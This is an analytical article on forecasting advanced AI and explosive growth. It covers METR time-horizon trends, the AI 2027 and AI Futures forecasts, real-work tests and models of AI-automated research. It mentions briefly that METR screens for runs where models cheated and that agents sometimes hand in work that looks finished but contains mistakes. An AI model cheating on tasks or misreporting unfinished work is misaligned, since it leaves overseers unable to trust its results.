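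The errors about test scores therefore bear mainly on when advanced AI will arrive, and much less on the chance that it would then cause explosive growth, which depends on factories, regulation and other things that no benchmark measures. Even so, a change in the arrival forecast alone could greatly raise the overall chance of explosive growth. Suppose the superforecasters of 2022 still thought rapid growth was only 29% likely once AI could replace human labour, but accepted a 60% chance of such AI by 2070, roughly what the 2026 panel's answers imply for non-physical work. Their chance of growth above 15% by 2070 would rise from 3.75% to about 17%. The revised figure should be somewhat lower, because the AI in the 2022 question also had to replace physical labour.

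## The trend in how long a task AI can finish

Test scores are hard to turn into a date for advanced AI, because each test has its own scale and stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure based on human working time, which has no upper limit. An AI's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons have grown so steadily that several forecasters now extend the trend to predict when advanced AI will arrive.

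### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, although METR relies on experts' estimates for some tasks. An AI model with suitable software tools then attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated before they count the results.

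METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance of success on 25-minute tasks. These two points imply that b is about 0.8, so GPT-5 had roughly a 94% chance of finishing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of finishing an eight-hour one.

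A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always succeeded on could already hand them over completely.

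### From 30 seconds to 27 hours

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The length of task AI can finish has been doubling faster. In a personal post in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest report, puts it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, task length grows tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months.

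METR has had to change its tasks twice as models improved. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR added longer ones in January 2026. METR (2026) found that the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days with the new tasks. This is only a partial check, because METR did not retest the oldest models and used their old scores in both calculations. The best models had nearly exhausted the new set too by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

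Measurements become unreliable near the top of the range because few tasks are long enough to test the best models. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably. AI companies also train their models on similar work, especially cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it introduced harder tasks for its November report.

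Comparing two individual models can therefore be misleading. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November is only a little over one doubling in nine months, which is slower than the old trend. But if the true figure in February was 5 hours, the bottom of the interval, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months. The trend across many models is better evidence than a comparison of any two, but its newest part depends on tasks that METR has only just started using.

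### Extending the trend to a year of work

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. That is 74 times 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. The table shows when AI would reach a 2,000-hour horizon for different doubling times, counting from November 2026.

| Time per doubling | Time to reach 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (the current pace) | 1.9 years | Autumn 2028 |
| 7 months (the long-run pace) | 3.6 years | Mid-2030 |
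| 1 year | 6.2 years | Early 2033 |
| 5 years | 31 years | End of 2057 |

AI would miss Davidson's 2080 deadline for a virtual worker only if each doubling in the length of task it can finish took more than eight and a half years, about 28 times as long as doublings take now.

But an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks would not necessarily be a virtual worker, partly because few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. GPT-5's 80% horizon was between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon. That is a difference of about 2.5 doublings, so requiring 80% reliability adds around nine months at the current pace. Even 80% is too low for much paid work, but METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require a large number of very short tasks.

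The people METR times are also new to each project. An employee who knows the project can be much faster, and the technology writer Ramez Naam mentions estimates of up to tenfold in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If a task that takes a newcomer 2,000 hours takes an experienced employee 200, AI needs another 3.3 doublings to match a year of that employee's work, which adds a year at the current pace.

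METR's tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none is physical. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of computer work, though with longer or shorter horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A virtual worker must be able to do every kind of remote work, so its arrival depends on the field where AI is furthest behind. If the horizon in some essential field were a thousandth of that in software, it would need ten more doublings, which would take three years at the current pace and ten years at one doubling a year.

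However, a year may be longer than necessary. Most office jobs consist of tasks that take hours or days, and colleagues and managers check the results along the way. AI that could reliably finish month-long tasks in every field might be able to do nearly all of these jobs.

### How AI 2027 turned the trend into dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It was based on a forecast of when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do all the programming at an AI company faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer.

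The forecasters used two methods. One extended METR's trend until the horizon reached a length they judged sufficient for a superhuman coder. The other started from the date when AI would reach the top score on a set of machine learning problems, then added time for each way real engineering is harder, such as larger codebases and slower feedback.

The first method depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 months, the one after that about four, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. In early 2025 the horizon was about an hour, or 11 doublings short of a working year. Those doublings would take four years and seven months at a steady five months each, but less than three years if each were 10% shorter than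 the last.

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a background in physics, published a critique of the model. On a curve like this, the starting point barely affects the date when the horizon becomes infinite. If the horizon in early 2025 had been a thousand times shorter, at under four seconds, it would still have become infinite after 50 months. METR's measurements therefore had little influence on the result when the model used this curve. titotal also objected that the curve fitted earlier horizons badly, and that a widely shared graph did not match the curve in the model.

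Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, acknowledged several mistakes but defended the curve's general shape. AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so doublings have to speed up before AI reaches that point. This is a good argument that the curve eventually bends upwards, but the forecast date depends on when and how sharply it bends, which the argument doesn't establish.

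Doubling times have since shortened, as the forecasters expected. The dispute matters less now because fewer doublings remain. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 22 months at a steady 3.6 months per doubling, and 17 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last.

The scenario's own horizons were too high. Readers of the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noticed in August 2025 that the scenario's curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes at that point. In the scenario, AI also scored 85% on a test of software repairs in August, but the best actual result was about 75%. According to Naam, the 80% horizon reached four hours in early 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the scenario was only a few months early. But the scenario's curve has since risen so steeply that, to match it, AI should now be completing tasks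 that take people months. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Model. The new model makes the time horizon depend on effective compute rather than the date, so slower growth in spending or chip production makes its predicted dates later. It also separates programming from "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In the model, once AI can do all the programming, its research taste largely determines how soon it no longer needs human researchers.

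Two of the model's milestones matter most here. A "superhuman AI researcher" can take over all of AI research but might be weak at other work. A "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate all white-collar work and is almost the same as Davidson's virtual worker.

The new model put full automation of programming several years later than the old one, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028, when the scenario came out, to around 2030 by November 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for automated programming about a year and a half earlier.

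The forecasters made a larger change in November 2026. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the forecasters now expect such a researcher during 2027 unless AI companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Davidson's 2021 estimate was 45% by 2080.

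The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with the research. On this measure, the world is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though measured horizons are well behind it. The estimate is a weak basis for moving a median by three years, because METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

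Forecasters who broadly agree with the group about the direction of AI give later dates. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, built a simpler version of the model with fewer assumptions. It projected 99% automation of AI research around 2032. METR published that result in February 2026, before the latest acceleration.

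The group's medians have moved later and then earlier within 20 months, so its current dates could easily be wrong by several years. But an error of that size makes no difference to whether a virtual worker arrives by 2080, which depends much more on whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work.

### Work without an answer key

METR can score most of its tasks automatically, which is possible only when the right result is clear in advance. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists other differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and few limit resources or penalize a single mistake. In the 2025 paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin concludes that the trend shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers.

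That goes too far, because in the same paper success rose at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. This suggests that messiness delays AI but doesn't stop it. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people were too slow by a constant factor, every horizon is too long, but the doubling time stays the same. A tenfold error would delay the projected dates by about 3.3 doublings.

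Even the messier half of those tasks was fairly tidy, since METR could score all of it automatically. In its November 2026 report, METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving at such tasks but are much stronger at programming, where they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Designing a useful evaluation takes something much like research taste, so the AI Futures Project's dates depend on fast improvement in an area where models are still weak.

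Epoch AI ran a more direct test of office work, using tasks from its own staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) compared six models with the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and none met it on any task. When staff graded the work by hand, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to find and correct their mistakes.

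The models averaged 82% but completed no task to standard, which suggests that they did most of each job and fell short on some part of it. An employee who only has to finish the job saves a lot of time, but the employer still needs that employee. Epoch AI has run this test at only one point in time, so the results don't show how quickly the remaining part is shrinking.

Paid freelance work is another way to test AI, because clients have already set the tasks and the price. In October 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is more useful as a baseline for measuring progress than as an estimate of what AI can do now.

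### How fast the gap is closing

The most useful record of progress on real work is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often AI agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents also sometimes hand in work that looks finished but has mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

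METR's formula can convert the table's figures into rough time horizons, if the two ranges stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. On that assumption, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work was about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. At that pace, it would reach 2,000 hours at the end of 2030.

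Reliability has improved much more slowly. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months. Growth is slow because success now depends less on the length of a task. Agents do far better on long tasks than they did in March, but many of their remaining failures have causes other than length, which affect short tasks too. At 19 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would not reach 2,000 hours until about 2046.

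That date is very uncertain. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated doubling time would fall from 19 months to about eight, and the date would move to about 2034. But Naam also uses OpenAI's more detailed data to estimate an 80% horizon, adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He puts it at about 16 minutes and finds that it grew slowly between June and October. Google's figures imply about nine minutes. Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too high for OpenAI's work and 41 times too high for Google's.

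A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI's time horizon on real work grew as fast as its horizon on METR's tasks, it would reach any given length only 18 months later. But the gap has been growing, at least at 80% reliability. This may be partly because researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

Even 2046 is more than thirty years before Davidson's deadline. Missing the deadline would probably require either a sharp slowdown or some essential kind of remote work in which AI hardly improves. OpenAI's records can't rule out the second possibility, because they cover only work at an AI company, where researchers know the tools best and have the strongest reasons to make them work.

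## A model of AI research done by AI

Most of the forecasts so far extend trends that human researchers produced. When AI does the research, an improvement in AI also improves the researchers, so progress could speed up without any more people. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out the conditions under which that would happen. They call growth "explosive" if its rate keeps rising, whatever its level, so their condition does not test whether growth passes 30% a year.

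### Research that improves the researcher

The model extends a standard equation from the economics of innovation. For a single field, it is

growth rate of technology = E^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology. For AI software, it could be how much useful work the software gets out of a given computer. E is research effort, λ measures how strongly progress responds when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If E stays fixed, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

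Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles whenever A does. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, usually written r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

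In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put numbers into this equation. Their co-authors include Davidson, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Jack Clark (an Anthropic co-founder). They start from an estimate that better software alone now doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of published estimates for three fields of AI research. These values give returns of about 1.39. The table compares this case with two others that start at the same pace.

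| Returns to research | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (λ = 0.8, β = 1) | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 15.7 months | 7.6 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.39 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 12 days | 1.5 years |

In the last row, progress becomes ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress takes five weeks. The time each doubling takes shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months.

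A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Most models of this kind rule that out, since researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and the returns were still 1.39, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. That is a small change, so the result depends mostly on whether the returns exceed 1.

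### Measuring the returns

When technology and research effort both grow steadily, economists can estimate the returns by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of technology by that of effort. Davidson and colleagues report that the number of people working at AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since ChatGPT came out. If software efficiency triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates, the returns are about 1.25. If it only doubles, they are about 0.8.

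*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates and adds a new one, based mainly on how fast the computation needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
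| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. The data on software progress are also poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates nearly tenfold. Chan and colleagues add that these estimates come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make the estimated returns too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low.

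### Software, hardware and the rest of technology

The 2026 model links research on AI software, computer hardware and technology in general. Better software makes AI systems better at research, so they can design better chips. Better chips can run more of these systems, which improve the software further. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. They add an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

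A simplified version shows how the loops combine. The size of the AI research workforce depends on the efficiency of the software, the computing power that a dollar buys and the number of dollars spent. These three multiply, so their growth rates add. If AI does only part of the research in a field, that field contributes in proportion. The strength of the whole loop is then

(share of software research automated × returns in software) + (share of hardware research automated × returns in hardware) + (response of research spending to a larger AI workforce)

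and growth accelerates if the total is above 1. This version assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research tasks, so the tasks left to people slow progress but never cap it.

Suppose AI does all software research, with returns of 0.8. The software loop alone would fade, because growth accelerates only if total returns exceed 1. If AI also does 5% of hardware research and the returns there are 5, hardware adds 0.25 and the total rises to 1.05, just above the threshold. If the returns in hardware are only 2, the total is 0.9. The economic loop would then have to add more than 0.1, which means that a 10% larger AI workforce would have to raise research spending by more than 1%. Loops that are too weak alone can therefore produce accelerating growth together, and when software is already close to the threshold, a small amount of automation elsewhere can be enough to pass it.

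### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

"Singularity" here has its mathematical meaning, that quantities such as the AI research workforce and economic output become infinite at a definite date, as in the curve Roodman fitted to past world output. Nobody expects this to happen, because computers have physical limits, and returns must eventually fall below 1 as technology approaches them. Before then, growth could be very fast for as long as the equation holds. Nobody knows how much software can improve before the equation stops holding.

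In the simplified version, the result depends most on software returns, because software is the only field whose returns count in full. Hardware with returns of 5 adds 0.25, so without the economic loop, growth would fade if software returns were below 0.75. Most ranges in the table of estimates include values that low.

The speed of automation matters too. In a more realistic model, some research tasks are hard to automate and slow down the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with such bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough. But Chan and colleagues point out that there are no good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

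### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computers both to run on and for their experiments, but the one-sector equation leaves out the experiments. If a new idea has to be tested at nearly the scale of the largest models, experiments need more computing power as the models grow, and a fixed stock of chips allows fewer of them. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion in that case. More efficient algorithms would not help, because any reduction in the computing power needed to test an idea at a given scale is offset by an equal increase in the scale of the largest models.

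The history of AI gives this objection some support. One study, which Tadepalli uses, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 is only about 9% a year, which implies returns of about 0.1 when compared with the growth in staff. Returns with a fixed stock of chips should be higher than that, since researchers could still discover methods that work well at today's scale. But if much of past software progress depended on ever larger computers, the usual estimates of returns are far too high for a world where computing power stops growing.

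The best reply is that small experiments can often predict what will work at large scale. METR (2026) gives an example from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest produced the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers later used to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. AI researchers might also get better at predicting large results from small tests. How often small tests predict large results is an open question, and AI companies have most of the data that could answer it.

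In the network model, hardware research eases the shortage because better chips provide more computing power. But a new chip design helps only after manufacturers have built it in large numbers. Chan and colleagues note that this usually takes years, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately.

### Twenty million researchers at once

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate is based on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and on the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI models used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. It assumes that AI with the skill of an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

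Twenty million researchers may not be able to work usefully on one problem. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would. Standard models allow for some duplication through λ, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. However many engineers there are, they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next.

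The number of researchers who can work together usefully depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as simulators that test many designs at once or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly than that, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

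Nobody has yet measured which of these cases applies. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know. But they may think too much alike, which would make many of them redundant. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but argues that past growth rates are not enough to show that it will, let alone when.

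Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a related conclusion by considering how long each round of improvement takes. Progress can become infinite by a definite date only if the rounds keep getting shorter without limit. If there is a shortest possible round, only finitely many rounds fit into any period. A major training run can currently take three months or more, but in the fastest row of the first table, software doubles every 12 days by the tenth doubling. To keep up that pace, developers would have to improve models between training runs, shorten the runs drastically or gain several doublings from each one.

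Such a limit would rule out a singularity but still allow very fast growth. Ord describes an old toy model in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, speed would never become infinite, but it would eventually grow 16-fold a year. Explosive economic growth requires only 30% a year, so these limits matter mainly if they take effect early.

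### More copies or better researchers

The basic equation also treats an improvement in the quality of AI researchers as an increase in their number. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford. That is hard to believe, and it is just as doubtful that millions of copies of a mediocre AI could replace a few excellent scientists.

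Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on the tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the remaining human tasks limit progress if only efficiency improves, and AI has to spread the same computing power over more tasks if only capability improves.

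Returns have to exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability, and Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. To allow for uncertainty, he ran 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain. In another 37% of the simulations, only capability improved fast enough. Better information about the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

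The capability figure is uncertain because it depends on how fast METR's time horizons double. In the data Tadepalli uses, they doubled every 131 days. With his other central values, the capability returns stay above 1 only if the doubling time is about 15 months or less. OpenAI's records of its own research tasks imply a doubling time of about five months for a 50% success rate, well below that limit. For an 80% success rate, the estimate is 19 months, which would lower the returns to 0.8, though this estimate is much less certain. If reliability matters more than occasional success, new abilities could be the bottleneck.

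Ord argues, by contrast, that models that measure only efficiency may understate what AI researchers could achieve, because those researchers could choose to work on making AI more intelligent whenever that helped more. Tadepalli's model also leaves out some of this improvement in intelligence, since it counts AI with better judgement than any human scientist only as a gain in efficiency. Such judgement is central to the AI Futures Model, which is one reason its dates are early.

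### Evidence that the loop has begun

AI now does much of the work at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

It is harder to say how much this speeds up research. METR (2026) compares several measures. Anthropic reported that AI led to an eightfold increase in the code its staff merged, while the staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. Another survey put the gain at about twofold, and both reports urge caution about such estimates. An increase in code does not imply an equal increase in progress, because programming is only part of research and some of the extra code may matter little. In a piece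 summarised in METR's *Notes*, METR's Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase implies a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers.

Controlled tests have produced less impressive results. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already excellent entry in the NanoGPT contest. METR estimates that human contributors spend about $2,500 for every 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 should buy about 4%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models achieved nothing. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. Stronger models have come out since, and AI agents had already earned credit for four records in the contest by April 2026. But the test results suggest that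 in mid-2026 AI was still much better at carrying out research than at finding new ideas in a field that people had already searched thoroughly.

The most direct evidence is METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. That period begins at about the same time as an earlier acceleration, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024, shortly before reasoning models appeared. The arrival of reasoning models therefore does not explain the newer increase, though larger budgets and more computing power could explain some of it.

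### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a longer record of its own progress. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the pretraining loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says recent models are below 0.8. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

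Loss has fallen unevenly. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Loss then fell steeply in 2026, beginning with GPT-5.3.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI doing AI research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Some of the change may come from a return to work on pretraining. Ord also suspects that the curve's shape could come from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small.

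Pachocki thinks that AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He bases this partly on mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. After OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began answering long-standing questions one after another. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, since a computer can check a proof without a costly experiment.

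Algorithms may also matter less to pretraining than this comparison suggests. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small-scale test that combined training methods published in each year from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from those years, and attributes most of the gains to better data. AI can help select and write training data, but Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress.

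Together, this evidence makes it likely that AI is already speeding up AI research, perhaps by a factor of about two. It does not establish that the returns exceed 1, because a one-off doubling in speed could happen even if they were well below 1. Returns above 1 would require progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power, and both have been growing quickly at AI companies. Chan and colleagues think that the gains are not yet large enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they expect newer systems to be close.

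### An earlier arrival and a faster economy

The claim that AI research done by AI will make sufficiently advanced AI arrive sooner is easy to confuse with the claim that it will raise growth in the whole economy.

The first claim does not need returns above 1. AI might take over AI research well before it can do every other kind of remote work, because AI research is almost entirely digital and often has clear measures of success. If a virtual worker needed software about a thousand times as efficient as the software that first automated AI research, efficiency would have to double ten times. In the first table, that takes a year and a half with returns of 1.39 and less than eight years with returns of 0.8. Even if the loop faded, it would produce a virtual worker long before Davidson's deadline of 2080, provided that more efficient software is enough to get there. More efficient software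 might not be enough in fields such as biology, where AI would have to learn from slow and expensive experiments instead of from its own quick attempts.

The loop matters most to the arrival date if other sources of progress stop. In the earlier illustration, where the gap was six orders of magnitude of effective compute, AI would arrive in 2032 at the recent rate of growth, and about two years sooner if algorithms improved twice as fast. In the slowest case, where only algorithms improved, doubling their rate of improvement would bring the date forward from 2079 to 2053.

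The second claim requires much more, because a thousandfold improvement in software does not by itself raise gross world product, which also depends on physical production and on weak links elsewhere in the economy. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress very much, because of regulation, slow experiments and supply chains for specialised materials.

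The network model does cover the whole economy, and output also becomes infinite in it. But because the model assumes that AI does only 5% of research outside software, this result depends on extraordinary growth in the AI workforce. In the simplified version, a field's technology grows at the growth rate of the AI workforce, multiplied by the field's returns and by the share of its research that AI does. If general technology has returns of 1 and AI does 5% of the research, the AI workforce would have to grow about 190-fold every year to improve general technology by 30% a year. If AI did 50% of the research, its workforce would have to grow by only 69% a year.

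In the equations, the software loop eventually produces any rate of growth, including 190-fold a year. But software might reach its limits first, in which case the economy would get a very large AI workforce and only a modest rise in growth. The economic claim is therefore far more secure if AI can do much of the research outside software, including building things and testing them in the physical world.

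## Robots and physical production

Virtual workers cannot do the physical work that most jobs involve, such as building houses, repairing machines or looking after patients. How soon explosive growth could follow their arrival therefore depends on how much remote work can achieve alone and how long it would take before robots could do the rest.

### What remote work alone would add

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett estimated what would happen if AI did all the remote work in the United States and people kept doing the physical work. He used a language model to sort the tasks in American occupations and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. He then assumed that AI would multiply the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the people it displaced would move into physical jobs.

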